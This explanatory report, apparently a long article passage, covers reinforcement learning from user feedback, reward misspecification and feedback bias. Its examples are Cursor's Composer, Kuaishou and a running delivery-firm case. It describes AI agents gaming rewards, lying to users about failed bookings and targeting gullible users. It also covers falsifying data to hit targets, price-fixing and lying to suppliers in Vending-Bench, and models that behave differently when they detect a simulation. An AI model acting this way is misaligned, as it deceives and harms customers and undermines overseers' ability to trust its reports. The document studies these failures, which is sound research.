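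#### What an A/B test adds

A randomised A/B test can measure re-deliveries and new wording directly, without probabilities from old logs. Both versions run at the same time, so a heatwave that spoils more food affects both groups.

An A/B test takes time and exposes customers to risk. With a standard deviation of 0.30, 500 cases per version give a margin of error of about 0.037, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 0.12. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.01, the firm would need about 14,000 cases per version, or nearly three months of its traffic. Old records are therefore useful for discarding weak candidates, and the A/B test for choosing among the rest. The release rules should set how many customers see a new version first.

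### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains Composer on real sessions because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. A language model can play the programmer, but its mistakes become part of the training. Jackson and colleagues avoid those mistakes by training on real users' reactions.

Each five-hour cycle begins with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. After scoring them, the training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. If tests, including CursorBench, show no significant regression, developers release the new version, and the next cycle uses data from its sessions.

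The speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy, meaning that nearly all the records come from the version in training. Shomil Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that an update points in the right direction on average only if the actions come from the policy that developers are updating. After one update, the existing records come from the previous policy.

Suppose the delivery firm's agent asks for a photograph in 5% of cases, mostly when a complaint is unclear, and those cases go well. If the firm trains repeatedly on the same records, each round makes the agent ask more often. Soon it asks 60% of customers, including those whose complaint was already clear, but the records don't show how they react. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as a reason for staying on-policy, since training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where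 it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress.

In live A/B tests, users kept more of Composer's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. The published results don't include how long the tests ran or how many edits each version made. The number of edits matters because users would also keep a larger share of them if the agent attempted only safe ones.

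#### Two exploits and their fixes

Composer often must call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first the developers discarded every record with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the agent solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. A broken call leaves no record, so training never makes it less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more common even though it never earns a reward. The developers fixed this by keeping records of broken calls and counting them as failures.

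In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but nothing in the reward stopped the agent from asking more and more. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring. They changed the reward and the rate stabilised, though they haven't published the new formula.

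Cursor's autocomplete model shows when a score of zero for doing nothing makes sense. In Jain's simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of typing, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

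Staying silent takes a programmer little effort, but answering a question takes time. Suppose Composer received a reward of 1 for an edit the user kept, −1 for an edit the user didn't keep, and 0 for a question. Asking would then have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of the user keeping the edit was below 50%. If the reward for a question were −0.3 instead, that threshold would fall to 35%.

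### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores data. But they also argue that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with" in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, which alerts developers to the exploit.

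In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano reports that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently there, including by trying tricks to raise the reward. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Programmers also tend to notice quickly when code doesn't run.

But as Jackson and colleagues state, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Both exploits arose because it didn't. Needless questions may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't correct the agent because the reward left it out. Developers caught the falling edit rate by monitoring a separate metric.

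Monitoring also works in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. AI monitoring tools helped the developers find both tricks before any customer did.

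Users are also unlikely to report exploits that they like. A customer who receives an undeserved refund, for example, has no reason to report it. Cursor's claim is most plausible when a fault hurts the user soon and visibly and the reward counts the user's reaction. Many of a support agent's possible failures don't meet those conditions.

### Real reactions or a reward model?

Kuaishou's recommender offers a rare live comparison between training on a reward model's predictions and training on users' actual behaviour. The user-feedback reward starts with how long a person watched a video. Raw seconds would favour long videos, so the developers compare each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches a one-minute video for 40 seconds, and 8 of 10 earlier viewings were no longer than that, the video scores 0.8. Videos in the top quarter of a batch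 count as +1, those the user marks as disliked count as −1, and training ignores the rest.

The developers tested both methods, and a combination, against the previous version of the recommender. The results for the main Kuaishou app were:

| Change from the previous version | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
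| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

User feedback led to slightly more time in the app than the reward model did, but far fewer likes, comments and forwards. The difference in time is 0.03 percentage points, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives no margin of error for it. All three versions also had a new architecture, which accounts for part of each gain.

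The two rewards differed in what they measured as well as in their source, so the experiment can't establish whether real reactions are a better source of reward than predictions. The reward model combined several objectives, while the feedback reward came mainly from watch time. A fair test would train a model to predict watch time, then compare using its predictions as the reward with using actual watch time.

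According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. They remove one source of error, the reward model, but watch time is still an imperfect measure of satisfaction. People may keep watching a video that upsets them, and few will press "dislike" every time this happens. They may also leave a useful video as soon as they have their answer. In the main one-week test of the finished system, time in the app rose by 0.467%, while a measure of seven-day retention rose by only 0.069%.

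Another test by the same developers supports using on-policy data. When they trained only on records from Kuaishou's older system, comments fell by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%. When they kept the amount of data about the same but included recommendations from their own model, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%. However, the gain in watch time shrank from 1.05% to 0.65%.

In a smaller group where the new recommender handled every request, views of videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7%. This drop mainly hurts the people who upload new videos, so it doesn't show up in a user's watch time.

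### Learning from whatever happens next

Many agents have no star ratings or watch time to learn from, but something nearly always follows their actions, such as a customer's reply, a program error or a completed payment. Wang and colleagues call this the next-state signal, and OpenClaw-RL turns it into training data in two ways.

For the simpler signal, a judge model receives the agent's action and what followed it. It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the delivery firm's agent apologises and the customer writes "I asked for a new delivery, not an apology", the apology probably gets −1.

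That message also contains a correction, which a single number can't convey. When the judge finds a correction, it writes a short hint, such as "Offer the remedy the customer asked for." The software adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its reply. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards the new ones. If the hint lowers the probability of a token from 0.6 to 0.2, training makes that token less likely in similar cases, even without a hint.

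A vague hint can change the model's token probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one that changes the model's set of most likely tokens the least. They also cap how much a single token can influence the update.

Cursor used a similar method when it trained Composer 2.5. If the model makes hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Inserting a hint at the point of the error that lists the available tools lets training correct that specific mistake.

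Wang and colleagues tested personal agents with a language model playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row:

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
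| Mem0, a memory system without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on both signals worked better than training on either alone. But with a separate model for each user, this training was no faster than storing preferences in memory. The averages come from five runs.

The simulated preferences were also much simpler than a customer's. The teaching assistant wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!". An agent can learn those habits without grading any better. Real replies are harder to interpret, since "thanks" may express relief or just politeness.

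In customer support, the last reply often solves the problem, and many customers then leave without writing again, so there is no next message from which to score that reply. The firm would have to wait for a later event, such as a completed delivery or a repeat complaint, and add it to the record. Otherwise the agent would learn mostly from the middle of conversations and from customers who were still unhappy enough to write.

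## How do agents exploit a reward that leaves something out?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward encourages and what its designers want. An agent is reward hacking when it exploits this mismatch to raise its reward without achieving the intended outcome. This can happen without a malicious agent or a careless company. Cursor's needless questions and the Meta chatbot's early goodbyes both came from plausible signals and ordinary training.

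### Four faults in a reward

The delivery firm could leave an objective out, give it the wrong weight, measure it badly or score it too early.

If the reward leaves out carbon and weights cost at 0.05, the agent learns to re-deliver every spoiled order. At 10,000 cases a month, re-delivery emits 21 tonnes of carbon, whereas vouchers would emit 1 tonne.

A wrong weight can do as much damage, especially when the firm rewards a step that is useful only as a means to an end. Suppose a solved case earns 1, and the agent earns another 0.05 each time it asks for a missing detail, because details help to solve cases. If a difficult case takes 40 steps, solving it earns about 0.025 per step, while asking a question at every step earns 0.05. An agent that maximises its average reward per step would never finish the case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind.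 In its example, a bonus worth a twentieth of the final reward keeps the agent at an intermediate goal, because going on to the final goal means a long wait before it can earn anything comparable again. If the firm's cases took only 10 steps, solving one would earn at least 0.1 per step, so the agent would do better to finish.

Faulty measurement can undermine an objective even when its weight is right. Suppose the firm penalises repeat contacts but counts only chats. The agent could end each apology by asking customers to telephone with any further problems. If two thirds of those who come back telephone, the logged repeat-contact rate after apologies falls from 15% to 5%, the same as after vouchers, and the penalty shrinks even though the agent hasn't solved any more cases.

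The firm may also use too short a horizon, the period over which it counts rewards. An agent that promises a new delivery without checking the stock might earn a same-day rating of 0.90. If half of those deliveries never arrive and the disappointed customers would lower their ratings to 0.10, the average after the delivery date would be 0.50, below the unchanged 0.70 for a voucher. If the firm asked for ratings on the same day, it would train the agent to make promises, but if it waited until after the delivery date, it would train the agent to send vouchers.

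Each fault needs a different fix. If the firm responded to the uncounted phone calls by raising the penalty for repeat contacts, the agent would gain even more from steering customers to the phone.

### Why an omitted objective gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse when it becomes harmful to optimise a reward that leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The person's problem is to

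maximise U(s₁, …, s_L) subject to C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0

U is the total value to the person, and C represents the limits on what is possible. Both rise with every attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum level. A robot acts for the person, but its reward depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot increases this reward step by step until it is as close to the maximum as possible.

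Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the reward couldn't have been at its maximum.

At the delivery firm, suppose an agent divides 100 staff hours a week between answering complaints and finding out why food spoils. Both have diminishing returns, and each is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it. The reward counts only the answers:

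| Hours on complaints | Hours on causes | Value of answers (the reward) | Value of finding causes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 89 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The reward and the total value rise together until the hours are evenly split. After that point, the reward keeps rising while the total falls. A firm that tested its agent only before that point would conclude that the reward worked.

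The second theorem states when such a fall is certain. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

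The fall is unavoidable if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some further technical assumptions hold. This is true whichever attributes the designer put in the reward and however the robot optimises it.

The condition on how far an attribute can fall explains why limits help. If a rule kept at least 20 hours on finding causes, the firm would end with a total of 134, the same as at the start. The theorem covers only the end of the process, not how soon the total starts to fall, and a firm that stopped at 50 hours would keep its gain. The theorem also doesn't apply to objectives that don't compete for resources. For example, polite wording uses almost none of the agent's resources, so the agent would gain little by dropping it.

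#### The proposed remedies

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything that its reward omits. Any gain in reward is then a gain in total value, provided the reward correctly measures the value of the attributes it includes. In the staffing example, this would block all improvement, because every extra hour spent on complaints is taken from finding causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a robot can't easily avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

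The other remedy is to revise the reward at regular intervals. This isn't enough if the robot may destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, because the person's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. But if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes only what it needs from omitted attributes, the person can reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees an improvement as long as the world stays close to its current state.

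With 20 hours on complaints, another hour on them adds about 1.1 to the total, while another hour on causes adds about 0.6, so the firm is right to reward answers at first. At 50 hours, another hour on either adds 0.7, and the firm should change the reward or stop. The guarantee holds only if the firm revises the reward fast enough to keep up with the agent's changes and the agent doesn't interfere with the revisions.

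Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each revision, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves all others unchanged. In practice, the sensitivities are hard to know. A firm that left carbon emissions out of the reward because it couldn't measure them would struggle to calculate how much another kilogram matters.

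### When is an imperfect reward harmless?

Every practical reward is imperfect, so a firm needs to know which imperfections matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a reward misspecified only if the policy that maximises it performs worse on the true objective than the best possible policy does. A reward with wrong numbers therefore does not count as misspecified if it still leads to the right behaviour.

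Leaving carbon out of the reward is harmful when the weight on cost is 0.05 but harmless when it is 0.07, because the apology then scores highest whether or not the firm counts carbon at 0.05 per kilogram. Overstating satisfaction with one action is also harmless if the error is smaller than the difference between that action's score and the highest score.

A harmless omission can become harmful without any change to the reward. Suppose the firm keeps the weight of 0.07 on cost, and a new contract cuts the cost of re-delivery from 9 to 7 euros. The reward omits carbon, so re-delivery now scores 0.41 and the apology 0.33, and the agent re-delivers. If the reward included carbon, re-delivery would score 0.305 and the apology 0.325, so the agent would choose the apology. The firm should recheck its reward whenever prices change or the agent gets a new tool.

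### Training on the reactions of simulated users

Experiments with language models support the worry that models find such faults during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on positive and negative reactions from simulated users. In each round, a model held conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies. Training then made replies from the best conversations more likely and replies from the worst ones less likely. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training.

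In the setting closest to customer support, an assistant's booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In the other settings, users asked for personal advice, talked about their problems or raised political questions. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged some users to take drugs or skip essential medicine, because the simulated users rewarded it for doing so. Before training, it had shown almost no problematic behavior, apart from some cases in the advice setting.

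#### Two per cent of users were enough

In these first tests, all users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy-like setting "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently. For example, it gave sensible advice to a man when his stored profile described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance over his wife and staff when the profile described him as gullible.

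An average score favours this kind of targeting. Suppose a payment fails at the delivery firm. Customers rate an honest explanation at 0.20. If the agent falsely claims that the money is on its way, 98% of customers rate the reply at 0.10, but 2% rate it at 0.90. Lying to everyone earns 0.116 on average, less than honesty earns. Lying only to the 2% and being honest with the rest earns 0.214. The firm would need thousands of cases to detect the gain of 0.014, which would then look like a slight improvement.

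The model could target these users because its stored memory contained clues about their character. In further tests where half the users were gameable, models also picked up on small differences in a first message or on how a user replied, though they distinguished users less accurately in some settings. A support agent without customer profiles would therefore have fewer clues, but it would still have some from customers' messages.

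Williams and colleagues report that harmful behaviour also spread beyond the conversations in which it was rewarded, consistently to related topics and often to other settings. A firm that trains its agent on refund cases therefore can't assume that any harmful behaviour the agent learns will be limited to those cases.

Standard tests missed most of this behavior. Scores for flattery and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were gameable, they didn't worsen at all. These tests average results over general prompts, which are unlikely to contain the clues that trigger the harmful replies.

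#### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But scores on the standard safety tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

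Filtering could stop the false claims in the booking task, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, because it could still benefit from hiding the tool's failures. When the tool failed for one user who wanted a film festival pass, the assistant didn't mention the error and suggested that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring. Similarly, a support agent that can't issue a refund might start asking customers whether their strawberries are really mouldy.

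### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Companies may also train agents to outperform a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

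After training with text feedback, the share of texts that a judge model flagged changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
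| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the 6.3% is Llama's result with the simpler training method, which raised false claims by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism. The "sales" figure is also a win rate, meaning that the simulated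 audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's about 56% of the time.

Some of the changes are small in absolute terms. With 1,024 products in the test, the rise in Qwen's false claims from 0.91% to 1.27% is about four more pitches. The judge flagged 0.68% of the untrained model's pitches in one run and 0.98% in another, a difference of three pitches. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. False sales claims and populism again rose on average, but average disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

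The evidence is therefore stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. The finding on sales pitches is the most relevant to a support agent. A firm that rewards its agent for keeping customers who want to cancel creates a similar incentive, because the agent can keep a customer by inventing a benefit.

### Targets written into instructions

The experiments so far changed the models' weights. A target in the instructions can lead to misconduct in a different way, by affecting which habits from earlier training the model uses.

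Li, Fung and colleagues tested this directly with 40 scenarios in which an honest agent would miss its target. The agents worked on a computer with files and a command line. Some checks were deliberately weak. For example, a script might check that a safety log existed but not whether its contents were real. Some agents deleted audit flags, created dummy files and invented patient data. One model overwrote 25 patients' laboratory values and called the original values probable data entry errors, although nothing in the records suggested this.

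Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. No model's score counted for its own runs. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation, so the results don't depend much on any one judge, although language models may make the same mistakes.

Nine of the 12 models committed violations in at least a quarter of their runs. Softening the wording of a target is a weak safeguard, because the average rate across all 12 models was still 29.2% when the prompt only described what a good result would bring, compared with 33.5% when it demanded the result. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate with the softer wording, but the difference was only three runs out of 40.

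Unlike cases where the reward omits an objective, these scenarios included instructions that stated the rules the agents broke. When the researchers later asked the models to assess their own conduct, many judged it unethical. Explaining the rules more clearly may not help much, because these models could recognise the violation and committed it anyway.

Newer models weren't reliably safer than their predecessors. Violation rates rose in four product families and fell in five. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but it was tested on only 40 scenarios, so its true violation rate across scenarios of this kind could be almost 9%.

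#### A shop run for profit

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending machine business with the single goal of making as much money as possible. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent writes emails, searches for products and checks its stock and cash. It directs a second agent to fill the machine, collect money and set prices. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

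Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 also formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena. Later Claude models didn't improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 performed worse but joined fewer cartels, and that testers found no deception. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the more recent Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

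In July 2026, Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 5, which competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only 8.54 dollars across six Arena runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though it didn't promise refunds and then withhold them, as Opus 4.6 had. Refunds reduce the balance, and the goal didn't include fairness to customers.

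Opus 5 also noted that fixing prices could break American competition law, but moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It broke 11 price truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In one case it left Kimi K3 unaware for a week that their deal was over. The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, because price-fixing agreements hurt customers, who benefit when the agreements collapse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

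It isn't clear that misconduct makes an agent more profitable. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, so he has an interest in the comparison. If he is right, honest strategies can succeed under a profit target, and whether an agent uses them depends heavily on the model.

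The published results can't separate the effect of the target from the model's other tendencies. To do that, Andon Labs would have to run the same shop under different goals, such as profit alone and profit with a minimum standard of customer service. Each model also had only a handful of runs, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

### Are the tests too artificial?

One objection is that a model may recognise a simulation and treat it as a game, in which lying to an imaginary supplier harms nobody. Anthropic's own tests support this objection. TechFeed notes that the company reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, only days before Andon Labs published its findings. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

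His reply weakens the objection but does not prove that the misconduct would occur in a real shop. Andon Labs could collect better evidence than most testers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Comparing the same model, with the same goal, in the simulation and on a physical machine would be far more informative than another simulated year.

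Another fair objection is that researchers build the temptation into their scenarios, so a firm would need to know how often its own cases create a similar conflict. If 1% of the delivery firm's 10,000 monthly cases did, and the agent broke a rule in 30% of those, there would be 30 violations a month. If only one case in 10,000 did, the same 30% rate would produce about one violation every three months.

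Another problem is that simulated users may reward things that real people would reject. Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. Users might do so because they like agreement, rate a reply before its consequences appear or cannot check what the agent did. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with human evaluators (Wen et al., 2024) in which training made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right.

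El and Zou checked their simulated audience against real people. Participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had produced almost the same result. This supports the use of simulated customers to measure persuasion, but the participants never received a product and so couldn't discover that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might reduce the problem.

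As with Cursor's live training, that correction depends on customers finding out in time. If an agent quietly discourages a customer's refund request, the customer may never learn that the payment system was down.

Both training studies used models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Better models might recognise and avoid harmful tactics, but they might also find subtler ones. Williams and colleagues expect subtler tactics, because the flaw is in the feedback and a stronger training method exploits it more effectively. Their experiments can't show whether this is right. When they trained the model over longer conversations, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

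### Repairing the reward

If a reward turns out to be wrong, developers usually retrain, watch what the agent does and edit the formula by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a more systematic method, Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = original reward + g

The correction g depends on the situation, the action and what happens next. In each round, developers train an agent on the current reward. People then see pairs of cases, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, such as an older version, and choose the better case in each pair. The software adjusts g to fit these choices, and the next round uses the repaired reward.

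Suppose a judge model has no access to the payment record, so it gives the delivery agent 3 points for a successful refund and also 3 points for falsely claiming one. It gives 1 point for an honest report that the payment failed. Reviewers who can see the record prefer the honest report to the false claim in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a 2-point lead for the honest report under the standard Bradley-Terry formula for preferences. The judge currently scores the false claim 2 points higher, so the repair has to shift the difference between them by 4 points.

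Raising the reward for the honest report from 1 to 5 points might teach the agent to cause failures, because a failed payment, honestly reported, would then earn more than a successful refund. Lowering the reward for the false claim from 3 to −1 avoids this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prefer to lower the reward for the worse case rather than raise it for the better one. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, their training method penalises changes to the better case's reward, so it mostly corrects the worse case's. When the original ranking is right, the method penalises changes to either. Both penalties fade over time, in case the original reward was too low for good behaviour rather than too high for bad behaviour.

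The method needs few comparisons if the original reward is wrong in only a few situations. On a set of tasks designed to produce reward hacking, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from preferences, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn a good policy. But these tasks weren't customer conversations, and the preferences came from a formula rather than from human reviewers, who get tired, disagree with each other and miss things.

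A repair can also correct only errors that reviewers can see. If they read the transcript without the payment record, they may well prefer the false claim. If they preferred it in 88% of comparisons, their choices would match the 2-point lead the judge gives it, and the software would not change the reward.

Reviewers have one advantage over customers as a source of feedback. As Williams and colleagues point out, an agent usually knows nothing about the person who will later review a case, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on reviewers in general.

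The delivery firm could therefore show reviewers the payment record, the cost and the estimated emissions next to each conversation. Reviewers would then notice when an agent re-delivers a two-euro punnet of strawberries across the city. They still couldn't judge whether the customer will order again in six months, so the firm needs to measure slow outcomes like this instead of relying on reviewers' opinions.

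## How does learning from feedback produce bias?

A reward can measure the right thing and still mislead an agent if most of the records come from one kind of customer. "Bias" here can mean either statistical bias or unfair treatment. An estimate is statistically biased if it would be wrong on average however many times the firm repeated the measurement. A group is treated unfairly if its members get worse service without a good reason.

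Biased estimates and unequal service can each occur without the other. If every customer rates the agent 0.1 too high, the average is biased but no group gets worse service. An agent with perfect estimates may still neglect a small group, because serving it well adds little to the overall average. But in a learning loop, biased estimates often lead to unequal service because the agent acts on them.

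### Customers who don't answer

Suppose the delivery firm is choosing between a short form and a guided chat for handling complaints. Half of its customers (group X) write in the firm's main language, and the other half (group Y) don't. Group X answers 40% of surveys and group Y answers 10%.

| Average satisfaction | Short form | Guided chat |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Group Y | 0.40 | 0.70 |
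| All customers | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Customers who answer the survey | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The guided chat is better overall, but four out of five survey answers come from group X, so the form appears better by 0.10. If the firm trains its agent on these answers, group Y's satisfaction will be 0.40 when it could have been 0.70. Sending ten times as many surveys would only make the wrong figure more precise.

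The usual correction is to weight each answer by one divided by the group's response rate. An answer from group X then counts 2.5 times and an answer from group Y ten times. With 1,000 customers in each group, the form's score is

(400 × 2.5 × 0.80 + 100 × 10 × 0.40) / 2,000 = 0.60

and the chat's score is 0.65, so the firm makes the right choice.

This works only if, within each group, whether a customer answers is unrelated to satisfaction. Suppose a score of 0.70 means that 70% of customers are satisfied. In group Y, satisfied users of the guided chat answer 7% of surveys, perhaps because they close the window once the problem is solved, while dissatisfied users answer 17%. The group's response rate is still 10%, but only 49% of its answers come from satisfied customers. After weighting, the chat scores (0.60 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.545, which is again lower than the form's score.

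The firm couldn't detect this error from the survey data. It would have to try to contact a random sample of the customers who didn't answer, for example by telephone, and some of them wouldn't respond to that either.

### Outcomes that appear only after an action

Even if every customer answered, the firm would still get ratings only for the actions its agent took, so some mistakes would last much longer than others. If the agent overrates vouchers for a group, it keeps sending them and the ratings correct the error. If it underrates them, it stops sending them and no longer gets the ratings that would correct the error.

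Small groups are more exposed to this. Suppose the true average for a voucher is 0.70, and the agent will stop sending vouchers if their measured average falls below 0.40, the average for an apology. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.30, the chance that the agent stops is roughly 2% after four vouchers and practically zero after 100. A firm that learns separately for 50 small groups should therefore expect about one of them to lose its vouchers through bad luck.

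#### The urn model

An agent's choices can also produce the evidence that seems to justify them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. Officers discover crimes only where the software sends them, and the software then learns from their discoveries. The delivery firm would have the same problem if its agent chose which district's complaints to investigate for false claims.

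In the model, an urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the agent draws a ball, investigates a complaint from that district and puts the ball back. If the complaint turns out to be false, the agent adds another ball of the same colour.

If false claims are equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. Suppose the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because staff used to check district A more often. The share of checks in A then settles at around 75%, typically within about 7 percentage points. District A continues to produce about the same share of the discoveries because that is where most of the checks are made.

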